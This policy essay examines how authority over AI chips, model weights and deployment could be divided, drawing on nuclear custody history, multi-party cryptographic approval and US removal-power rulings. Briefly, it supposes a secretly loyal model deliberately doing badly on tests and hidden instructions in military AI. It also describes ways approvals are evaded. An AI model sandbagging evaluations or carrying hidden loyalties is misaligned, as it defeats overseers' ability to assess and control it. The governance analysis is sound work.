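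A practice alert in June 1955 had also exposed serious delays in the plan for handing over the remaining weapons in an emergency. In April 1956 Eisenhower approved their automatic transfer as soon as any of several senior commanders declared a defense emergency. The agreement between the Atomic Energy Commission and the Department of Defense required no report to the president or the commission's chairman until the transfer had begun. In 1959 Eisenhower gave the military the large bombs at its bases. The following year he took back some control by requiring an order from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) or someone above them before the rest could be transferred.

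*Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* summarizes the commission's account of these events for President Kennedy's national security adviser. The account dates the end of any concerted effort to defend civilian control to the spring of 1956. The commission resisted once more in February 1961, when it delayed a large transfer that Eisenhower had ordered four days before leaving office. It said Kennedy should have time to review the order, and the Joint Chiefs protested. In May Kennedy approved the transfer, except for additional weapons meant for allied forces. Holding the weapons had let the commission delay the transfer for a few months, but only because the new president was willing to reconsider the order.

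By 1966 the commission was due to keep only about 6 percent of the stockpile. Its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving that up too, which would eliminate 36 jobs and save $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967.

Wellerstein (2012), in *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb*, finds no single decision that ended civilian custody. He attributes the change to the growing danger of a sudden Soviet attack, to commissioners who fought less hard than Lilienthal had, and to new weapons whose cores could not be removed. He notes that engineers could have kept the cores removable if the government had cared enough about civilian custody. But the case for readiness was much stronger in 1967 than in 1948, because missiles had cut the time for a decision from hours to minutes. A warhead had to be on its missile before a crisis began, but its crew did not need to be able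 to set it off.

### Locks in place of custodians

A permissive action link separates possession of a nuclear weapon from the ability to detonate it. It is a coded lock built into the weapon, which cannot detonate as designed until someone enters the right code. Some later versions also disable the weapon after several wrong attempts. A squadron can keep a bomb on its aircraft while a higher headquarters keeps the code. Proposals for multi-party locks on AI chips borrow this basic idea.

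The Joint Committee pressed for these locks after some of its members toured bases in Europe in late 1960. Allied pilots there were on fifteen-minute alert in planes that carried American bombs, although American law forbade foreign governments to possess them. The Pentagon said the bombs were still in American custody because American guards controlled access to them. Representative Chet Holifield, who led the tour, had told officials that he could accept this while a plane was on the ground, but not "after the wheels are up". His group recommended the locks for all the weapons in NATO Europe, and Kennedy ordered them for NATO weapons in June 1962.

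Feaver describes the problem as making weapons that always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Locks prevent unauthorized use better than guards do, because a rebellious officer can overpower a guard or give him a false order. But the Navy's submarine missiles went without such locks for decades, because a crew that could not receive the code would be unable to retaliate.

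The locks also restrained different people than the commission had. The commission had been a separate institution with its own reasons to object, whereas the codes passed down the president's own chain of command. A permissive action link can stop a colonel, a thief or an ally from using a weapon, but not the president.

### The Joint Committee and the end of the commission

Only the Joint Committee was in a position to check the president, and its legal powers grew. In 1954 Congress required both the Defense Department and the commission to keep the committee fully informed. In 1958 Congress gained sixty days to review military atomic agreements with allies and the power to cancel them by a vote of both houses. Legislative vetoes of this kind ended with *INS v. Chadha* in 1983.

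The committee often had to fight for information. Around 1960, its staff director, Ramey, complained in his paper *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy* that the Defense Department reported only "significant" matters, and only after its final decision. The committee had to ask before anyone officially told it about the "two-key" system, under which an American and an ally each held a key to launch certain missiles. The department kept the system classified as secret even after newspapers had printed photographs of it.

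The committee also challenged the commission at times. In 1959 its chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, published a Defense Department report showing that fallout from weapons tests was coming down much faster than the commission had predicted. But the two usually agreed on the size of the programme. The committee pushed for more plutonium, and in 1958 Congress authorised a $145 million plutonium reactor at Hanford, in Washington State. Committee members also championed civilian nuclear power. Ramey became a commissioner in 1962. The committee was a real check on secrecy and on military arrangements with allies, but it did little to limit the programme's growth, which most of its members wanted.

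The commission had a similar conflict of interest. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors and made the commission responsible both for promoting nuclear power and for deciding whether each plant was safe enough to license. An official who delayed a plant was holding back an industry that his colleagues were trying to build. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the commission's environmental reviews did not meet legal requirements. Hearings soon afterwards revealed that some of the commission's own experts doubted the emergency cooling systems meant to prevent a meltdown.

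Congress broke up the commission in 1974. It gave licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and research and weapons production to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy three years later. The oil shortage of 1973 was another reason for the breakup, because it led the government to want one agency to research every source of energy.

The Joint Committee lasted less than three years after the commission ended. Opponents of nuclear power saw it as the industry's protector, other committees wanted its work, and most of its long-serving leaders had left Congress. The House took away its power over legislation in January 1977. Congress abolished it that summer and divided its responsibilities among several committees, so the industry's critics no longer had to go through a single group of nuclear power supporters.

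### Why possession was a weak check

The commissioners served fixed terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. This made them fairly independent on paper, but they still had to obey a presidential order to hand over the bombs. They could resist only by arguing or delaying. The law could have required the commission's consent to each transfer, but that would have let five unelected people keep weapons from an elected president during a war.

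The commission also had less reason to keep custody of the weapons. Lilienthal had fought for custody because he believed that a new agency's first few years would settle how much power it had later. Under his successors, the commission's main military work was making bombs, and it could keep growing no matter who stored them, so by 1966 it lost almost nothing by giving up custody.

The commission's defences were also too weak for the pressure on it. The Berlin blockade, the Korean War and the Soviet bomb each gave the military a new reason to ask for weapons, and nothing in the Act required the military to return them to the commission when a crisis passed.

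Civilian custody may still have been useful while it lasted. Wellerstein suspects that a more casual attitude to the bomb in those early years could have been disastrous. That is impossible to prove, but the military did not have a complete atomic bomb before 1951, so it could not have used one on its own.

### What is different about AI

The government owned the bombs and the material in them, so a president could move them by signing an order. Private companies own most frontier models and many of the chips that run them. To get a model's weights, a president would have to buy them, persuade the company to hand them over, or find a law that forces it to. The company has more to lose than the commission did, because its weights are its main product.

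Uranium was scarce at first, and a bomb can be in only one place. When Truman sent nine bombs to Guam, the commission had nine fewer, and everyone involved could count them. An AI model's weights can be copied any number of times, and the original holder may not know how many copies exist. Once a custodian has released one copy, guarding the original no longer stops others from using the model. Chips are more like uranium because they are physical objects that inspectors can count.

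The commission also had no private competitor at home. A general it turned away could not buy a bomb from another supplier, whereas a government refused by one AI company can often buy AI from another. A president can reserve the decision to drop a bomb for himself because it is a single, rare act, but more than a billion people use AI, so nobody could personally approve each use.

A government-run AI project would look much more like the Atomic Energy Commission. Forethought wants someone to design such a project before a crisis, with several groups on its governing board, compulsory outside audits and powers that expire on a fixed date. It also notes that the Federation of American Scientists, the model for its proposed coalition of AI researchers, supported McMahon's bill. Expiry dates would address what happened after 1950, when custody of atomic weapons moved from the commission to the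 military and did not return, but the board would also need the right to refuse an order to hand over the model weights.

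## Dividing authority over chips, model weights and deployment

A board's power to withhold a model's weights offers little protection if the person asking can get the same model elsewhere. Using a frontier model on a large scale requires chips to run it, the weights, and control over deployment, meaning control over who may use it and for what. A leading developer usually has sole control of the weights and deployment, and owns or rents the chips.

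Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, explain how this could leave a few people with far better AI than everyone else. They call this danger exclusive access and expect it to develop in two stages. First, fewer organisations stay at the frontier, because training runs cost more each year and the first developer to automate AI research may pull away from the rest. They cite an estimate that four months of fully automated research would have a 40 percent chance of matching the progress of three earlier years. Second, access narrows inside the leading organisation. Many employees use its best models today because they do the research. If AI did the research instead, only the chief executive and a few others would need access, and they could demand a version without safeguards or monitoring to save time.

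The first stage has not happened so far. As of April 2025, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led a difficult science test that Davidson and colleagues used as a yardstick, and those three still make the strongest public models. The second stage is harder to observe, because much of it would happen inside companies.

### Compute: permission to start a training run

The owner of a large cluster of chips can train a powerful model without asking anyone, and a company that rents out chips can stop a customer by closing their account. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that cloud companies already do this routinely. But each company controls only its own chips, so a customer can move to another provider or divide the work among several, and no provider can stop buyers who run their own chips. Control over the supply of new chips is more concentrated.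 In 2023 TSMC, Samsung and Intel dominated the manufacture of advanced chips, and American export controls restrict who can buy them.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) first set out a way to share authority over large training runs, a "start switch" that several parties would control jointly. Chips would begin a large run only after every required party had digitally signed the request. The signers might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that the states that produce advanced chips could agree to require this feature.

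The 2024 proposal cites the permissive action links on nuclear weapons as a precedent. The comparison is loose because the codes for those locks pass down a single chain of command. Signatures from bodies that don't answer to one another would be a stronger check on whoever is at the top. The proposal also warns that each party with a veto would gain enormous power over technical progress. Signers would also need to know enough about a run to judge it, but the developer would want to keep the details secret.

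### How k-of-n approval works

Under a k-of-n rule, n parties hold keys, and an act goes ahead once any k of them agree. Joint authority requires all n to agree (k = n), and parallel authority requires only one (k = 1). Blocking an act takes n − k + 1 refusals, so under a 3-of-5 rule any three holders can approve a training run and any three can stop it.

Each holder has a private key for signing, and the chips store matching public keys, which can check signatures but not produce them. A developer submits a request that states the code, the number of chips, the amount of computation and an end date. Holders who approve sign that exact request, and if the developer changes it afterwards, the signatures no longer match. The chips start only if they find at least k valid signatures.

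Raising k makes it harder for a thief to collect enough keys, but it also makes it more likely that too few holders can be reached when someone needs a decision. Suppose a thief has a 10 percent chance of getting any given holder's key, each holder has a 10 percent chance of being out of reach, and these chances are independent. The rules then compare as follows.

| Rule | A thief gets enough keys | Too few holders are available |
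|---|---|---|
| One holder | 10% | 10% |
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The 3-of-5 rule makes both failures much rarer than with a single holder. Most of the gain disappears if all five holders store their keys with the same contractor or owe their posts to the same minister.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that could enforce such a rule against their own owners. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that controls everything going in and out. Breaking into the case would erase the keys and could destroy the chip. To run large jobs, the owner would need a licence signed by one government, most of a group of governments, or all of them, depending on the rule. The licence has to expire because an owner who controls the chip's connections could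 block an order to stop, but would gain nothing by blocking a renewal.

Petrie and colleagues also propose a "bill of rights" for owners, under which some work, such as anything on a small cluster, would stay allowed even if every government refused a licence. This limits what the licensing bodies can demand. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the list of protected work later, since it would be hard to make owners install the correction.

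*Resourced Authority* (2026) argues that whoever holds the key that signs the licences is the governing authority. If a statute named five approving bodies but one official kept all five keys, the other four would have only what Madison called a parchment barrier to stop that official from acting alone.

No working system of this kind exists. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms in April 2026 and put multi-party approval of training runs in the lowest category, as a speculative idea without a prototype. Nobody has settled how to choose the signers, how to manage their keys or what should happen when one doesn't respond. Some of the parts are closer to ready. Nvidia's H100 chip, for example, can already check that its basic software carries a valid signature. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) describes a design in which the locks would take up less than 1 percent of an H100's area,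 so silicon would not be the main cost.

Time is a bigger problem. Ansari cites an estimate that meters to count a chip's computation would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take four more years to spread widely. Work that began in April 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and 2034. Cloud companies could apply a k-of-n rule in ordinary software much sooner, but they could also change the software.

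A developer can get around a rule that covers only large training runs. Ansari lists four ways to do it: improve an existing model with a little more training, teach a new model from a larger one, train a model below the limit and enlarge it afterwards, or give the finished model more computing time for each answer. Start-ups have also begun training models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and connected at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by frontier standards, but distributed training is improving quickly. The chips also can't detect a user's purpose. Petrie and colleagues point out that a search for security flaws looks the same whether the user means to repair or exploit them.

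A state that makes its own chips could leave the agreement by producing ordinary ones. In a simple model by Petrie and colleagues, states stay if a defector has at most a 75 percent chance of winning the race, an uncoordinated race carries at least a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and victory is worth at most about 1.5 times the existing balance of power. If defeat and catastrophe both count as zero, leaving at those limits is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01, compared with 1 for staying. The limits are therefore roughly the break-even point, and a government more confident of winning would leave.

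### Weights: keys in several hands

Anyone with a readable copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model, copy it again, or train away its safeguards without anyone else knowing. For most frontier models, the people who can do this work for the developer. Customers must accept the developer's terms or use another model. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs to read its own breach logs* reports that security staff at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, to investigate a break-in.

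Custodians can divide control by encrypting the weights and splitting the key. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 7. Its owner draws the line y = 7 + 3x and gives three custodians one point each: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and read the key from its value at x = 0. One alone can't, because a line through a single point could have any value there. To require six custodians, the owner uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

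Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) applies this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work better or more cheaply than people. Nine founding countries would each hold part of the encrypted weights, and six of them would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the model. Half the data centres would be in the United States, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut them down. The arrangement is meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it succeeds.

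Under the project's voting rules, the United States would have 52 percent of the votes, and releasing weights would need two thirds of the votes as well as two thirds of the founders. The United States could therefore block a release but not approve one alone. However, six of the other eight founders could combine their parts of the key and decrypt the model without American consent. To make the vote binding, the founders would have to require the American part of the key as well.

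Several parties can also share access to a model without holding a copy. Petrie and colleagues describe weights that only approved chips can decrypt. A leading state could then let a rival use its model privately but not copy it or remove its safeguards. Davidson and colleagues would require several people's permission to use a version without safeguards. They would also store a digital fingerprint of the weights in several safe places, so that anyone with the fingerprint could detect tampering. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a training method that puts public and restricted capabilities in one set of weights and gives different users different levels of access.

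All these methods can fail if someone steals a readable copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, the security company Irregular's summary of a report it wrote with the research organisation RAND, counts 38 ways to attack a developer's weights. According to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), the same RAND work found that companies may be unable to keep out determined states without government help. Accepting that help also carries a risk, because the agency best able to guard the weights may work for the president whom the divided key is supposed to restrain.

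### Deployment: public, internal and government use

Whoever controls deployment decides which customers get a model, which safeguards apply, and who may use it without those safeguards. Developers mostly make these decisions themselves. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, calls the resulting rules fragmented and ad hoc, and notes that governments are trying to take back some control. In 2026 the US government claimed a share of this authority through an early-access order and an export-control directive.

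Requiring approval only when a model is released would be too late, because developers use their models in-house for months beforehand. Davidson and colleagues cite OpenAI's o3, which the company demonstrated in December 2024 and had still not released the following April. If research speeds up as much as they fear, the most dangerous period may end before the public release. Internal use therefore needs its own approval, with limits on who can use the model, how much computing power each person gets, and versions without safeguards.

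Government use also needs separate approval, since an official can misuse a model that is safe for public use. Davidson and colleagues suggest contracts that let either the company or the government veto especially dangerous projects. They also suggest that the armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers, so that no single company could control all the weapons through hidden instructions.

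The right amount of sharing depends on what the model can do. Davidson and colleagues would give strong hacking abilities first to the people who secure critical systems. They would let employees and outside auditors use models that can do AI research to look for hidden loyalties. They would share strategic advice as widely as possible, including with every political party. They would keep military research restricted but have more than one government body oversee it.

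These approvals are easy to evade by relabelling the work. A company can call full internal use "testing", and an agency can describe surveillance as research. A secretly loyal model could also deliberately do badly on the tests that decide which rules apply. Approvals work better if they name the users and the permitted tasks, and if someone outside the organisation can read the logs.

### One project or several

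Governments could merge the leading Western developers into one project. It would have no Western competitor to race against, so it could slow down when its models became dangerous, and governments could give it more help against spies. But its leaders would have exclusive access to its models almost by definition, and outsiders might lack AI good enough to check its systems. Every ministry and army would depend on the same supplier. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* concludes that the overall effect is very unclear, but tentatively suggests that centralising would do harm because it concentrates power.

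The choice between several developers and a single project also determines how much effect a refusal has. Several developers hold parallel authority, so a refusal by one does not bind the others, though they can inspect one another's systems. With a single project, a refusal by its board would bind everyone, and if someone captured the board, its decisions would still bind everyone.

If governments do centralise AI development, Davidson and colleagues want the legislature to approve the appointment and removal of the project's leaders. They want several public bodies, including committees and courts, to oversee the work. They also propose licensing several companies to adapt the project's models and sell access to them, which would separate training from deployment and give buyers a choice of sellers.

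Forethought's plan for an international project gives member countries both the powers to check one another and a motive to use them. Each country would insist on checks because it would fear losing power to the others for as long as they remained rivals. The plan does less to check the United States, whose 52 percent share gives it control of most ordinary decisions, presumably including many of the small ones by which it could gain more control.

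### The "Madisonian architecture" of *The Digital Gorilla*

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, use Madison's name for a much broader plan. They treat some AI systems as a fourth power in society, alongside the people, the state and business. They mean that these systems have power of their own, not that the systems are persons. Their "Madisonian architecture" has eight mechanisms. Four spread authority: a local veto over the use of AI, competition between public, private and open models, a human right to override software, and expiry dates on AI's authority to decide. The other four centralise it: legal duties of care for those who deploy AI, oversight bodies with subpoena power, a list of decisions closed to AI, and publicly owned AI infrastructure.

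They do not give any of the holders a reason to use these powers. They compare AI governance to a game in which each actor tries to keep or expand its power while others check it, so they assume the motive that Madison tried to build into offices. A mayor with a local veto may gain more by accepting free policing software than by refusing it. A doctor who overrides a diagnostic system will take the blame if the patient dies, but may escape it by following the system's advice, so she has a reason not to use her power. Treating the state as a single actor also hides the rivalry between a president and a legislature.

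Two of the eight need less help, because an expiry date takes effect without anyone acting and competing developers already want one another's customers. But a company that wants to outsell its rival has no particular reason to protect the people the rival's model monitors.

### A design with three bodies

Suppose a country has chips of the kind Petrie and colleagues describe and divides authority among three bodies. A compute authority licenses large training runs and the chips that run the finished models. A custodian holds the keys to the weights. A release board approves public, internal and government use separately. The chips run a frontier model only after verifying a current licence, a key from the custodian and a permission from the board.

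In an honest release, a company asks to train a model and the compute authority signs a licence. The chips encrypt the weights from the first day, so the company never has a readable copy. The board then lets 200 employees and outside testers use the model for six weeks. They find that it helps people break into computer networks. The company adds safeguards, and the board approves the new version for the public. The custodian checks that the weights match the fingerprint of the version the testers saw, then releases the key to the listed data centres.

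Suppose that a minister and the company's chief executive want a copy of the model without safeguards for a covert campaign against the opposition. The head of the compute authority owes the minister a favour and licenses 5,000 chips. The custodian finds no matching permission and withholds the key. The plotters could relabel the campaign as security research, but the board's research permission covers only named staff, and outsiders read the logs. They might do better with a weaker model that anyone can download, which the design does not prevent.

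The board could split evenly over renewing permission for a model that hospitals use. If permission lapsed, the hospitals would lose their software, and any member could demand a favour in return for a vote to renew. Letting permission continue would avoid this, but members who liked a harmful release could then keep it available by stalling. Different defaults for different uses reduce both problems. Existing public uses could continue for six months on their last approved terms, while internal use of unreleased models and new government uses would stop. Fewer innocent people depend on the stopped uses, which also carry a higher risk of exclusive access.

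In an emergency, such as a public model helping criminals to shut down hospitals, any one of the three bodies could suspend the model for three days, and a second would have to agree to extend the suspension. Other emergencies require using an unreleased model quickly, for example to find flaws in the power grid before a foreign attacker does. Two of the three bodies could then approve its use for seven days, and all three would have to agree to continue.

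That exception is the design's weakest point. If each body independently has a 30 percent chance of wrongly approving an abusive request, there is a 2.7 percent chance that all three approve it, but a 21.6 percent chance that at least two do. Anyone planning an abuse would therefore try to create an emergency. The time limit helps only if the weights stay inside the approved chips. An agency with a readable copy of the weights could keep using it after day seven, just as Truman's nine bombs did not have to be returned from Guam.

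The four conditions drawn from Federalist 51 expose other weaknesses.

- Independence: neither the company nor any official who wants to use the model may choose, pay or dismiss the members of the three bodies.
- Means: the board needs a signing key of its own. If it could only write to the custodian, it would depend on the custodian's goodwill.
- Motive: a compute authority that lives on licence fees gains by approving everything, and a custodian may care no more about its keys than the Atomic Energy Commission finally cared about its bombs. Making the custodian pay damages for any copy that escapes would give it a reason to refuse, though it might then refuse honest researchers too. The board could include people who would lose most from misuse, such as members of the opposition.
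- Proportion: the compute authority could starve any developer of chips, so owners need the protected list of small uses. The custodian's keys become more valuable as the models improve, so its defences have to grow with them.

### Copies, open models, delay and collusion

The design assumes that no readable copy of the weights exists outside the approved chips. Developers already have readable copies of their current models, and a custodian who took over the keys would have to trust them to have deleted those copies. A single leaked copy would end the custodian's power over that model and remove most of the board's power over it. The compute authority would keep some influence, because running millions of copies takes many chips.

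Open models limit the design in a similar way. In 2025 Davidson and colleagues wrote that groups with fewer resources could often match a frontier capability within one or two years. The best downloadable models are now only months behind, so the three bodies can divide control over little more than a temporary lead. That lead may still be worth having, because defenders who get a new hacking ability several months before everyone else can repair many of the flaws it finds.

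Delay also has drawbacks. Suppose three bodies review a request one after another and each takes two weeks, so that an approval takes six weeks. If four months of automated research really did match three years of earlier progress, a six-week wait would hold up about a year's worth of that progress. A foreign rival might use the time to catch up, and hospitals would wait longer for better defences. The bodies could save four weeks by working at the same time. But Forethought wants its international project partly because the project could pause for months at dangerous moments, so some of the delay may be intended.

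Collusion is harder to deal with because a valid signature doesn't show why somebody gave it. The three bodies could keep the best models from the public, use them for their own ends and protect one another's budgets. Requiring more signatures would not help if all the signers shared the gains. Automatic alerts to outsiders might not help either, since the colluding bodies could control the systems that send them. A better protection is to let people who hold no key and don't share in the gains inspect every approval, including who signed it and which uses it allowed.

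## Which institutions could hold the separate powers

The three-body design depends on members whom no official with a stake in their decisions can dismiss. Congress used to provide this protection by creating commissions whose members a president could remove only for neglect or misconduct. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended that option for most American regulators, so anyone who wants to divide authority over AI has to consider more carefully which other institutions could hold part of it.

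### A regulator the president can dismiss

In March 2025, President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. A 1914 law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The Supreme Court had upheld the law in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, because it regarded the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. The Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

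Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, who cannot carry out the laws alone and so must be able to dismiss the people who help him. In his view, this also lets voters know whom to blame. Roberts relied heavily on Madison, who told Congress in 1789 that removing officers was part of the executive power, which the legislature had no right to reduce. Madison described a "chain of dependence" in which every officer would depend on the president, and the president on the community.

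This position is compatible with Madison's wish for departments with wills of their own, because Federalist 51 sets the branches against each other without dividing the executive. But Madison did divide the legislature because he thought it the strongest branch, and by that reasoning a much stronger executive might need dividing too. He also told Congress that there could be strong reasons why the comptroller of the Treasury, whose work was partly judicial, should not serve at the president's pleasure. Roberts replied that Madison actually proposed a fixed term "unless sooner removed by the President".

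Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Kagan and Jackson, dissented. She argued that the Constitution does not mention removal and so leaves the question to Congress and the president, and that more than a dozen presidents had accepted agencies like the FTC. Congress gave these agencies broad powers because they would be somewhat independent of the White House. She also pointed out that firing defeats the other safeguards. A law can reserve seats for the opposition party, but a president can dismiss whoever holds them, and the FTC was down to two members. The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026) is harsher and accuses Roberts of picking the historical evidence that suited him.

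Justice Gorsuch joined the majority but worried about the result. Congress had let these agencies write rules and judge cases, and the president now controls that work as well. He quoted Federalist 47 on the accumulation of powers and imagined a company out of favour with the White House. The company gets through one agency's investigation, but a second agency outlaws one of its normal practices and a third puts it on trial. Power over AI licences would give such a president another way to punish companies.

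### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five Supreme Court justices kept the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Trump had tried to remove Governor Lisa Cook in August 2025 over allegations, which she denied, that she had committed mortgage fraud before taking office. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), no president had previously tried to remove a governor in the bank's 111 years. The Court held that she was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them, and that judges could keep her in office while she sued. It did not decide whether the allegations, if true, would justify removing her.

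Roberts and Kavanaugh were the only justices in both majorities. They distinguished the Federal Reserve by its historical predecessors, two national banks that early Congresses had created and presidents did not fully control. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court may look for similar precedents from the founding era when it considers other officials. Justice Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

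An AI regulator has a good practical claim to the same treatment. A president facing an election might want lower interest rates, and might also want a regulator to approve a friendly company's model or delay a hostile company's. But nobody in 1791 regulated anything like a frontier model, so supporters of an independent AI regulator can't use the argument from history.

### What Congress can still build

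In the majority's view, an agency uses executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. Writing binding rules, judging cases in-house and suing in the government's name all count. An AI regulator that licensed or blocked models would almost certainly be using executive power, so the president could dismiss its head at will.

The Court left more room for bodies whose powers are "of an investigative and informative nature" and help Congress to legislate. Congress could therefore probably protect an inspectorate from presidential control if it only tested models and reported what it found. A body that could also give orders, such as an order to stop a model, would probably have to answer to the president.

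Congress can still make a dependent regulator harder to misuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists rules requiring a quorum (a minimum number of members present) or a supermajority vote, and the Senate's power to reject nominees. It notes that the Court has never questioned Congress's authority to set general procedures for agencies.

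How well these rules work depends on their details. Suppose an AI commission has three members from the president's party and two from the opposition, and releasing a frontier model takes four votes, so at least one opposition member must agree. If the president fires both opposition members, the remaining three cannot approve anything, so he gains nothing. If the law instead requires four fifths of the members *then serving*, the three can approve any release he wants. And if companies can release models unless four members vote to stop them, firing two members leaves too few votes to stop any release.

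A supermajority rule restrains the president best when a model's release needs approval and the law fixes the number of votes required. But a vacancy can then delay safe models too. A president can also nominate someone who belongs to the opposition party only in name, and the Senate would have to notice and reject the nominee.

Congress's control of spending is a limited check on regulators. Congress can punish a regulator that blocks too much by cutting its budget, but cutting a lax regulator's budget would help companies that wanted to escape oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) observes that a federal requirement to test models before release would be only as strong as the capacity of the Commerce Department's testing office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress could have more influence by putting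 conditions on other agencies' money. It could, for example, forbid the armed forces to pay for any model that an outside body had not examined.

### Why Congress cannot keep a veto for itself

The simplest check would let either house of Congress cancel a regulator's decision. Congress wrote nearly 300 such legislative vetoes into law over about fifty years, until the Supreme Court ruled against them in *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

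Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had stayed in the United States after his visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, but the law let either house overrule such decisions, and in 1975 the House of Representatives voted to deport him and five others. The Court held that a vote changing a person's legal rights is legislation, which must pass both houses and go to the president, who can veto it. In *Slaughter*, Roberts recalled that the popularity of legislative vetoes had only made the Court examine them more closely.

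A law therefore cannot let a Senate committee revoke a model's licence. It can require the regulator to announce an approval thirty days before it takes effect, which gives Congress time to act, but a president who wanted the approval would veto any bill to block it. Expiry dates avoid this problem. If an emergency permission to use an unreleased model lapsed after thirty days, a president who wanted to extend it would need Congress to pass a new law.

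### Three bills and one person who can fire the blocker

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act began in July as a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among its sponsors, but only Trahan has formally backed the revised version. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy.

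| Bill | Who tests models | Who can block one | If nobody decides | Who can dismiss the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Regulator in the Commerce Department | Release probably goes ahead | The president |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Regulator in the Commerce Department, by withholding approval | Release waits | The president |
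| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary | Release probably goes ahead | The president |

The last column is the same for all three. The president has always been able to dismiss the commerce secretary at will, and after *Slaughter* he could do the same to a new regulator with power to block models. The bills differ more in how a president could abuse them. Under the MONITOR Act's licensing system, he could hold back a disfavoured company's model by having officials do nothing. Under the other two, he would have to order a block, which the company could challenge in court. But he could protect a friendly company by doing nothing, and courts seldom force the executive to act against someone it has decided to leave alone.

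The SAFE AI Act would regulate the companies' internal work most extensively. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as public release. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require people to keep overseeing the work. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start only after 18 months.

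The bill is meant to ensure that safety "never depends on a company's promise", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office. Under the current draft, safety would still depend a good deal on the commerce secretary's willingness to act. The evaluators' jobs may not be secure either. *A President Unbound*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, notes that *Slaughter* left open whether civil servants can keep their protection from dismissal, and Gorsuch mentions a 2026 rule that weakened that protection for tens of thousands of posts.

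Of the draft's provisions, the liability rule relies least on the president. It would make developers pay for harm that their models do to third parties through actions nobody intended. If a runaway model destroyed a hospital's records, the hospital would have lawyers, a financial motive to sue and access to judges with permanent tenure. But liability compensates victims only after the harm, and a company cannot fully pay for a catastrophe that costs more than it owns.

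None of these proposals is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but the full House had not voted on any of them. Trump could also veto any bill the new Congress passes.

### The states as a second security

State officials have the independence from the president that federal regulators now lack. Voters in California, New York and Illinois elect their own governors and attorneys general, whom the president cannot dismiss. Madison's claim that the state and federal governments would control each other is therefore more useful for dividing authority over AI than it was before *Slaughter*.

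California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds a requirement the other two lack, an independent audit of large developers every year from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

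These laws mainly produce information rather than stop anything. No state official can use them to refuse a licence for a training run, and a fine of $1 million is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that New York's law covers. But an incident report can give shareholders, customers or a congressional committee the evidence they need to act, without their having to ask the president for it.

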